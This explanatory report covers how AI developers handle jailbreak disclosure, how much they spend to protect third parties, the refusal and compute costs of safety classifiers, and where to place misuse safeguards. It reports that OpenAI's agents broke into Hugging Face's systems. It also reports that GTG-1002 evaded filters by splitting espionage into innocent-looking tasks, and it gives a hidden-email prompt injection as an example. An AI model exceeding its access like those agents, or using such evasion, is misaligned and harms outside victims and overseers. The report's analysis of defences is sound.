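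After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, with much looser terms. The main account of these terms, and of OpenAI's, is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager who has found jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

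| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | What the researcher may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's AI bounty | None as such; content reports go through the product | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal ones that extract detailed harmful answers | Nothing about the jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Ones that affect Fable 5's cyber safeguards; unpaid | The finding, after agreeing on timing; the researcher may also tell other affected developers |
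| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related output | Ones that accepted participants find within its scope | Nothing; prompts, outputs, findings and communications are all confidential |

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form through which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty programme has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons is therefore slightly too strong for Anthropic. It is more accurate for some other developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for such reports. He received only an automated reply.

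The researcher with the threat-writing prompt is even worse off, because her finding involves neither biology nor hacking and so fits none of the programmes in the table. At Google she could click "thumbs-down" and choose the label "Offensive/Unsafe". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they received no acknowledgement and had nowhere to explain a method. The button is suited to reporting a single reply, but she needs to report a method that can produce thousands of them.

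### Outside grading and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers shouldn't be the only judges of these reports. Confirming a universal jailbreak embarrasses a developer that has boasted about its safeguards, so the developer has a motive to grade the finding low. Outsiders can't check the grade if the rubric is secret. One developer may also give top severity to a finding that hardly interests another. Gleave says that developers listen to his organisation, which has contacts at several companies, but even then they dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs.

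They want developers to make four changes now:

- publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, ideally with an appeal to an independent assessor
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreak data and repairs with one another regularly
- let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and let them inform governments and other affected developers at any time

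A longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house, to which a researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would check who the researcher is, grade the finding with outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would keep the details secret for a limited period while the developers made repairs. Afterwards it would pay the researcher a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, help the researcher publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

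Their model is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that feeds reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

The developers' strongest reason for caution is that a working jailbreak is dangerous while anyone can still use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they object to permanent secrecy. They point out that a researcher who can't publish or get a fair grade may post the technique on social media or sell it, in which case the secrecy protects nobody.

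Google's other reason is that fixing content problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a deadline for publication would fit badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's repair in June supports them to some extent, since it took less than three weeks. But that repair targeted one specific technique while the model was switched off, and a company can't count on doing it every time. (A developer may also have legal reasons for not wanting a record of known dangers.)

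A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Its graders for biology would need to see dangerous answers, and few people are qualified to judge them. Testing organisations such as Gleave's could also gain work from it. These are reasons to design the clearing house carefully, but they don't make it any better for each developer to grade the jailbreaks reported in its own models.

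CNAS would give much of this job to the government, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, testing it on other models, and assessing its severity. Government specialists could handle classified information that a non-profit could not. But developers might hesitate to send reports voluntarily to the Commerce Department after it barred much of the world from using Fable 5 in June 2026. Resilient Cyber prefers an industry body such as OWASP, a security non-profit already developing a scoring system for flaws in AI systems. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation isn't disinterested either.

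Anthropic has promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids, it says it will begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. These commitments help speed up the response, but Anthropic still decides what counts as severe.

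### Victims with nothing to patch

The timetable in the clearing house proposal comes from ordinary software, where disclosure helps the people at risk. A researcher tells the vendor about a flaw, the vendor writes a patch, and customers learn from a public notice that they should install it. A hospital can update its machines that night. If the vendor does nothing, a hospital that knows about the flaw can at least disconnect its machines, which is why researchers insist on publishing eventually even without the vendor's consent.

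When a jailbreak could harm third parties, such as the recipient of a threat or people downwind of a chemical weapon, the potential victims have no patch to install. The developer can repair a hosted model for all its users at once. Publishing a notice before the repair would help attackers and give the potential victims almost nothing to do, so there is a stronger case than usual for keeping the details secret until the repair is finished.

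The same reasoning makes permanent secrecy harder to defend once every affected developer has repaired its model, because the victims then gain little from it and the public loses a way to learn how often safeguards fail. A developer could fairly reply that a repair rarely covers every variant, so an old prompt may still help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not to hide the jailbreak's existence, its severity or the time the repair took.

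Cyber jailbreaks are a partial exception. If a jailbroken model finds a new flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can install a patch once the software's maker has written one. So the model's developer needs to report the guardrail failure to its own engineers and the software flaw to the software's maker. CNAS similarly suggests that, after a serious cyber jailbreak, the government could help strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target.

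Models with downloadable weights are an exception in the other direction. Their developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting for a fix may mean never publishing. An early warning could still help a website that expects a surge in generated abuse, or other developers about to release similar models.

Fixing a jailbreak also does nothing about text the model has already written. Someone may have been using the threat-writing prompt for weeks before the researcher found it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. A developer with such records could search them for earlier uses of a reported technique. For the threat-writing prompt, the records might include the name, and perhaps the address, of someone who is about to receive a threat.

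If a search for earlier uses of a jailbreak finds a message suggesting that someone is in danger, the developer may be the only party that knows. It is still hard to decide whether to warn that person or tell the police, because the search intrudes on other users and the message may be fiction or a joke. The developer's procedure for closing a jailbreak report should therefore include this search and name who decides what to do if it finds someone at risk.

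## Deciding how much to spend on preventing harm to others

A developer has to spend money to repair a jailbreak, search a month of records for people at risk or pay researchers for reports, and most of the people this work protects will never be its customers. If the developer spends only as much as its own losses justify, it will usually spend too little on protecting them.

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes that cyberattacks impose externalities, and that companies may therefore invest less in security than would be best for society. It calls this underinvestment rational, because a company may be judging its own interests correctly.

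### Forged return addresses

Internet engineers have faced a simple case of this problem for decades. Every packet carries its sender's address, and a sender can forge it. Suppose an attacker wants to take a hospital's website offline. He sends small queries to thousands of servers and gives the hospital's address as his own. The servers reply to the hospital, often with far more data than the queries contained, and the website stops working.

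The network that the man's packets leave from is in the best position to stop him, because its engineers know which addresses belong to its customers. They can set the routers to discard outgoing packets that carry any other address. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has recommended this since 2000 in BCP 38. CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California San Diego, also considers this filtering necessary to defeat these attacks.

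The operator that filters pays for the engineers' time and risks discarding an honest customer's packets. The benefit goes to the hospital, which is probably on another network. The operator's own customers are hardly any safer, because the forged packets aimed at them mostly come from networks it doesn't control.

More than 25 years after the recommendation, many networks still don't filter. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, combines results from several testing methods used in January 2026. Of the 2,648 networks tested under IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, 11.0% stopped outgoing forged packets in every test and 85.8% stopped them in none. These figures probably overstate the problem, because one of the methods can detect only networks that don't filter.

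Volunteers' tests give a more favourable estimate. In CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, 202 of 777 IPv4 networks (26%) let at least some forged packets out. Volunteers may use better-run networks than most people, so the true share is probably between the two estimates.

If self-interest explains the lag, networks should be more willing to filter incoming forged packets than outgoing ones, because incoming filtering protects their own machines. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found consistent incoming filtering in 24.4% of the IPv4 address blocks they tested, compared with 11.2% for outgoing. Among whole networks, however, 3.9% consistently filtered incoming packets, compared with 11.0% for outgoing. Neither comparison is very reliable, because the methods differ for the two directions.

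Voluntary promises seem to help somewhat. Members of the MANRS initiative agree to follow good practice in routing traffic, and the initiative recommends this kind of filtering but doesn't require it. Among its members, 37.5% filtered outgoing packets consistently, compared with 10.1% of other networks. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove membership causes filtering, and careful operators may be more likely to join. About half of the members tested showed no outgoing filtering, and only 1.6% of networks belong to MANRS.

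### A stranger's loss in the risk register

Many companies keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong and what it would cost them. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a standard published by The Open Group, is a common way to estimate those costs in dollars. The analyst estimates how often a harmful event will occur and how much the company will lose each time.

FAIR divides the loss into two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the staff time needed to deal with it. Secondary loss comes from how other people react, for example when customers leave, a regulator imposes a fine or a victim sues. A stranger's injury therefore counts only if the stranger or someone else does something that costs the company money.

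For example, suppose that people use a chatbot to write threats in 1,000 cases a year, and that each recipient loses $8,000 through missed work, new locks and perhaps a move. The recipients lose $8 million altogether. Five of them trace the messages to the developer and sue, which costs it $60,000 each in legal fees and settlements. News coverage costs it another $50,000 in cancelled subscriptions. If we ignore staff time, the register shows a loss of $350,000, a little over 4% of the harm. (These figures are invented.)

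If the chatbot's text became harder to trace, fewer recipients would sue, so the risk recorded in the register would fall even though the recipients would lose just as much.

An analyst could repeat the same calculation for people outside the company. The register would then have one column for the company's losses and another for everyone else's. Managers could see what they are leaving out, but they still wouldn't know how much to spend.

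### The Gordon-Loeb model

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model of how much a company should spend to protect its information. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, their rule is to keep spending until the expected benefit of a little more protection equals its cost.

Suppose that a company faces a chance v of a breach if it spends nothing, and would lose L dollars if one occurred. It spends z dollars on protection, and α measures how well that money works. In one version of the model, the chance of a breach after spending z is

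v/(αz + 1).

The first dollars reduce the chance most, and each later dollar reduces it by less. The company wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss:

C(z) = z + vL/(αz + 1).

One more dollar adds $1 to the first term and takes about αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars off the second. At the best level of spending these are equal, so (αz + 1)² = αvL, which gives

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

For a chatbot developer, a "breach" could mean that someone gets past the safeguards and causes a serious incident in a given year. Suppose v is 10%, α is 0.0001 per dollar, and an incident would cost the developer $10 million and third parties $990 million.

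| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts everyone's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from an incident | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Best spending | $90,000 | $990,000 |
| Chance of an incident | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $9.9 million | $0.99 million |

Spending the extra $900,000 would reduce the outsiders' expected loss by $8.91 million but the developer's own expected loss by only $90,000. This would leave the developer $810,000 worse off, so a finance director who considered only the company's accounts would be right to turn down the proposal.

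The loss in the second column is 100 times larger, but the best amount to spend is only 11 times larger, because protection has diminishing returns. A developer that takes harm to outsiders seriously therefore doesn't have to spend without limit.

The optimal spending under the formula can also be zero. With these values of v and α, that happens whenever the developer's own loss is $100,000 or less. A developer that expected to lose $60,000 from an incident would spend nothing on preventing it, even if third parties stood to lose a billion dollars.

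Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended the model to outside losses in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). In the original model, the best spending never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the loss a company would expect if it spent nothing, at least for the families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied. The extended version raises this ceiling by about 37% of the expected outside loss. In the example above, the ceiling rises from about $370,000 to about $37 million, though the best spending is far below it in both cases.

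### Where misuse breaks the assumptions

The assumption that a year has either one breach or none is the easiest to fix. Somebody will almost certainly obtain something harmful from a popular chatbot. The algebra still works if the developer lets v be the expected number of incidents and L the average loss from each.

The model also needs a value for α, and nobody seems to have a good one for language model safeguards. This makes the right budget very uncertain, but the comparison between the two columns doesn't depend much on α. If spending were a tenth as effective as in the example, the best budget would be about $216,000 on the private view and $3.1 million on the wider one. If it were ten times as effective, the figures would be about $31,000 and $315,000. In each case, counting the outsiders makes the best budget at least ten times larger.

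Harm may also not fall smoothly as spending rises. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, many users can exploit it at once, and the developer's spending on a repair may achieve nothing until the repair is complete. In that case, it makes more sense to compare the total cost of the repair with the total reduction in harm.

The assumption that the threat stays the same is harder to fix. A thief who wants one company's records has to attack that company or whoever else holds them, but someone who wants a threatening message can use another chatbot. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the Gordon-Loeb model to cover attackers who switch to another target, and protection that changes both the chance of an attack and the loss from it. For a threat model, this means that someone blocked by one developer's service may still cause the harm using another.

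In the model, a 1% chance of losing $10 million also counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. This is reasonable for the many moderate risks a company faces, but much less so for a disaster that could kill thousands of people. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the damage is large enough, its own loss stops growing while outsiders' losses continue to rise.

Finally, L has to be in dollars, so the team must put a price on a woman's fear or leave her out of the estimate. Its estimate of outside harm may already have a very wide range. The team can still use the formula in reverse, working from a proposed budget to the loss it implies. With v and α as in the example, a developer that proposes to spend $90,000 is acting as though an incident would cost $10 million in total. A manager may find it easier to judge whether that figure is too low than to name the right one.

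### What the safeguards cost

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the only cost of protection is the company's money. Safeguards against misuse also hurt users when they block honest requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured two drawbacks of programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs against a written set of rules. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which would add $237 million a year for a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models.

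A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage design that uses less compute. A very simple check screens every exchange, and the second stage is a larger classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system refused 0.05% of real queries. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The compute overhead was 3.5%, but the researchers measured it relative to the previous generation of classifiers, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.7%.

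Some of the refused requests were probably harmful, so these rates are upper limits on how often the classifiers block an honest user. Small percentages still add up. Suppose that a service receives 100 million requests a day, that every refusal is a mistake, and that each mistake costs the user 50 cents' worth of time:

| Share of requests refused | Mistakes per day | Cost to users per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
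| 0.38% | 380,000 | $69 million |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | $9 million |

If the classifier prevented all of the added harm in the invented weapon case, estimated at $20 million a year, it would be worth using at the lower refusal rate but not at the higher one, ignoring computing costs. But the estimate ranged from zero to $200 million, and near the top of that range the classifier would be worth using even at the higher rate. Reducing mistaken refusals can therefore help protect third parties too, because it makes a safeguard easier to justify when the size of the danger is unknown.

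Developers hear more from the users whom safeguards obstruct than from the third parties whom safeguards protect. A programmer whose request is blocked can complain that afternoon and cancel her subscription, and the developer can identify her and calculate the lost revenue. If a safeguard is too weak, the strangers it was meant to protect can't complain in time to prevent the harm. A product team that responds to the complaints it receives will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards.

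Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as installing patches. The two groups in between are high-risk and low-risk "dual use" requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic says it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

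The margin blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests, which Anthropic doesn't consider very worrying, and some entirely benign ones. Anthropic also expects to block penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows it can trust.

The margin burdens these users, who have done nothing wrong. It may also harm people who don't use Fable 5. For example, if a hospital's security engineer can't get help with a flaw, the patients whose records it exposes are worse off. A threat model that includes a safeguard's benefits to third parties should also include its harms to them.

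Even so, Anthropic's margin may not be too wide, because blocking an attack on a power grid could outweigh a great many failed debugging sessions. A developer has to consider both attacks and complaints when deciding how wide the margin should be. Better access controls would reduce the conflict, because the developer could give vetted testers help that it withholds from anonymous accounts.

### When attackers can switch to a rival

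Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, and misuse of the two models causes $20 million of harm a year. Each developer can buy a strong safeguard for $5 million. If only one does, most attackers move to the other model.

| Who buys the safeguard | Total cost | Remaining harm | Cost plus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| One developer | $5 million | $16 million | $21 million |
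| Both | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |

Society does best if both developers buy it. But the first to do so pays $5 million to prevent $4 million of harm. Even if that developer cared about strangers' losses exactly as much as its own, it would be right to hesitate unless it expected the other to follow.

Once its rival has the safeguard, the second developer can prevent a further $14 million of harm by spending $5 million on its own. It will do so if it cares fully about outsiders, but if it bears only a tenth of the harm, it will decline, because the safeguard would save it only $1.4 million.

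Distrust among developers and disregard for harm to outsiders are therefore separate problems. Developers that care about outsiders but don't trust one another can solve the first by promising to match each other's safeguards. Such a promise doesn't solve the second, because developers that ignore most of the harm would rather break it.

Anthropic's safety rules have moved towards conditional promises of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the older version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing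 ahead".

The current version, 3.4, gives the reasoning at more length. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
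- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment is the matching promise from the example. It applies when all of Anthropic's rivals already have strong protections, and leaves open what Anthropic will do if only some of them do.

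These clauses cover less misuse than they might appear to. "Highly capable" refers to models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It says it expects to do this regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

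A clause in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for severe risks, lets the company lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

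There is a reasonable case for loosening a safeguard if every attacker can already use an unprotected rival, because the safeguard then burdens honest users and protects nobody. But some attackers won't switch because they don't know about the rival, and others because they find it less useful or harder to get. The condition about overall risk also has a "boiling frog" problem, since several developers could loosen their safeguards one after another.

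The clause may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### The share that developers already bear

A developer could object that the example with $10 million of private losses and $990 million of outside losses is unfair, because companies that harm strangers already lose money through lawsuits, fines and damaged reputations. Companies also adapt to legislation before a court gets involved. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

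The objection has more force than it might seem to, because the first dollars of protection do the most good. Here is the Gordon-Loeb example again, with the developer bearing different shares of the $990 million on top of its own $10 million:

| Share of outside loss the developer bears | Best spending | Chance of an incident | Expected harm to outsiders, before compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
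| None | $90,000 | 1% | $9.9 million |
| 1% | $131,000 | 0.71% | $7.0 million |
| 10% | $320,000 | 0.30% | $3.0 million |
| All | $990,000 | 0.1% | $0.99 million |

A developer that bears only a tenth of the outside loss achieves more than three quarters of the possible reduction in harm, so the law can change companies' behaviour a great deal without making them pay for everything. To use this table, we need to know how much of the outside loss companies bear. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to assess that share for security failures.

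There is also some evidence that developers will accept large costs after a public failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI has since introduced requires about 20% extra computing. This monitoring seems to be aimed at OpenAI's own models and not at users who misuse them, so its cost doesn't directly measure what the company would spend on preventing misuse. The failure was also unusually prominent, and the victim was a well-known company that could describe what happened.

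How much a developer loses from misuse seems to depend heavily on who notices it. Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new. A developer whose chatbot writes a thousand threatening messages may lose nothing if the recipients never learn where the text came from. If developers bear 10% of the harm on average, they could bear well over 10% for harms that reach the news and almost none for the rest.

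Insurance doesn't remove this difference, because liability insurance pays only when someone makes a claim. It can still change how much a developer spends on prevention. An insurer that charged less for better safeguards would give developers a reason to act before anyone was hurt, while a flat premium would weaken the reason they already had. If the policy excludes generative AI, the company has to pay claims itself. A large developer might then spend more on prevention, but a small deployer with few assets might accept the risk of bankruptcy, which would leave its victims with nobody to collect from.

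A team can estimate the share of harm that falls on the developer separately for each row of its threat model. Where that share is close to zero, the company's ordinary budgeting would lead it to spend almost nothing on prevention, so a manager has to set that budget deliberately, based on the estimated harm to outsiders.

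## Choosing where to put the safeguard

Once a manager has set a budget for protecting people outside the company, the team has to decide how to spend it. A bank spends most of its security budget on protecting itself. A developer has more choice about where to put safeguards, because the harm from misuse happens elsewhere and reaches people through several steps. When a man asks a chatbot for a message to frighten his former partner, his request goes through an app and an account to the model, and the message later goes through a phone network to her phone. Someone could stop the request or the message at any of these points.

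*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides safeguards into those in the model, the system around it, and the wider society. A threat model needs a slightly finer division, because a filter and an account check are both part of the system but rely on different evidence.

| Place | Evidence available there | Who bears the burden | What gets past |
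| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model and its filters | The text of an exchange, before the answer goes out | Honest users whose requests look dangerous | Requests that look harmless without their context |
| The user's account | Everything the user has done with this developer's models, and perhaps the user's identity | All users, who lose some privacy; small organisations that fail the vetting | Harm that takes one message; attackers who use another model or another person's account |
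| The deployer's product | What the product is for and what it can reach | The deployer and its customers, who get a more limited product | Anyone who uses the model elsewhere; a dishonest deployer |
| The victim's defences, or a physical bottleneck | The attack itself, or an order for the materials | Victims, suppliers and the suppliers' honest customers | Attacks on people who can't defend themselves; harm that needs no special materials |

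Of these safeguards, only a filter can act before the harmful text exists, so it is valuable when a single answer could do the damage. Its weakness is that it relies only on the text, and a prompt does not reliably show who is doing the work or under what authorisation. In describing the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says these two facts separate a legitimate penetration test from a harmful intrusion.

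A filter also covers only what its developer built it to cover. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects. A team that lists a classifier as the safeguard against a threat should check that it is meant for that threat.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Some attacks look harmless in each exchange and suspicious only over days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

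The group chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the targets' networks for weaknesses, break in and sort the stolen data. The operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

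The targets were third parties, since a company could be attacked through Anthropic's model without having any dealings with Anthropic. A filter that judged one task at a time had little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", though the report doesn't explain what the trigger was.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans may have spared some targets the group hadn't yet breached.

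But a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours, far less than ten days, to copy a database, identify the most powerful user accounts and create a hidden account for later use. Evidence also suggests that the group handed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove hidden accounts from their networks, so the notification probably mattered more to them than the group's ban from Claude.

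### Doubts about the report

Outsiders could check very little of this account. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complains that the report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attacker. He says the techniques were standard and existing tools can detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that nobody outside knew which tasks the model had sped up.

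Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with organisations that have agreements with it. He also said that building the software that directed Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic corrected its announcement the day after publishing it, changing the description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

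Most of these doubts are about how much the model added. That matters more for estimating harm than for deciding whether to monitor accounts, since the group was using the accounts either way. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought that a state group wanting secrecy would have built its own tools instead of using a major American company's model, and that this one may have wanted publicity. This is speculation about motive, but if careful attackers avoid monitored services, monitoring will mostly find attackers who are careless or don't mind being caught.

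Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed, so counting bans doesn't resolve where to put the safeguard.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, now works much as GTG-1002 did. In one case, criminals stole keys for an AI service from a company they had attacked. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. The key belonged to a real customer, so a check on who had opened the account would have found nothing wrong.

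### Vetting users

When text can't separate a defender from an attacker, a developer can ask for proof of identity and loosen the filters for people it trusts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test that shows how much then depends on the account. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, with the filters set for different levels of access:

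| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model is the same in each row. A thief who took over a Red Team account would presumably do as well as its owner, so the public now depends on the customer to protect the login.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak have come to look rather similar:

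| Work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence, such as analysing malware | Defense Access, for organisations and qualifying individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks, such as penetration tests | Red Team Access, for organisations only | Daybreak Red, for organisations, with a few exceptions |
| The most sensitive work | Specialized Access, for a few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval within Daybreak Red |

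Specialized Access succeeded Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. According to a 6 October update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company merged the project into the verification programme and moved existing members to the top tier. Help Net Security says that Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government. Anthropic still blocks even Red Team users from actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

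For Daybreak, OpenAI requires individual applicants to verify their identity and use a physical security key, which a thief can't copy by stealing a password. After approval, an administrator or user must still switch on the looser filters. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters only on some models. On OpenAI's flagship Astra models, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else.

Vetting has its own errors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials, people change jobs, and legitimate organisations can employ dishonest insiders. It also warns that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. A large bank's security team will meet them more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, even though the volunteer may protect more third parties.

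### Limits set by the deployer

A deployer often knows what its product is for, but the developer may not. A travel firm with a booking assistant can block everything except travel, so it doesn't have to decide which chemistry questions are harmless.

The deployer also controls what the model can do. If an email assistant needs its user's approval before forwarding messages to a new address, a hidden instruction in an email can't make it send his inbox to a stranger unless he agrees. This protection works even if the model tries to follow the instruction. However, the user has to make an extra click, and he may start agreeing without reading.

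A careless deployer can undo the developer's check. If a security firm with access to Daybreak connected it to a public chatbot, anyone on the internet could use Daybreak with its looser filters, even though OpenAI had vetted only the firm. OpenAI therefore forbids resale and customer-facing use of Daybreak, and sends firms that want to build products for outside customers to a partner programme. OpenAI says its engineers help those partners build and test their products, including the safeguards.

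None of this affects someone who opens an account with the developer directly. For most kinds of misuse, an attacker who runs into limits on one product will switch to another.

### Patching software and screening DNA orders

Safeguards can also go in the systems that attackers would target. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. Router owners who install the fixes are safer from those attacks whichever model the attacker uses, and whether or not they use OpenAI's products themselves.

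Developers now pay for some of this work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch figure of $1.2 million for OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The search led to patches for 948 potential issues, or about $1,300 each. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Those who can register include local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. The credits are for OpenAI's own services, so they probably cost the company less than $1 billion.

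Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure doesn't measure how many of these flaws have been repaired on users' machines.

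Attackers adapt to defences too. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Patches work better against this than detection, because rewriting the malware doesn't reopen the flaw it relied on.

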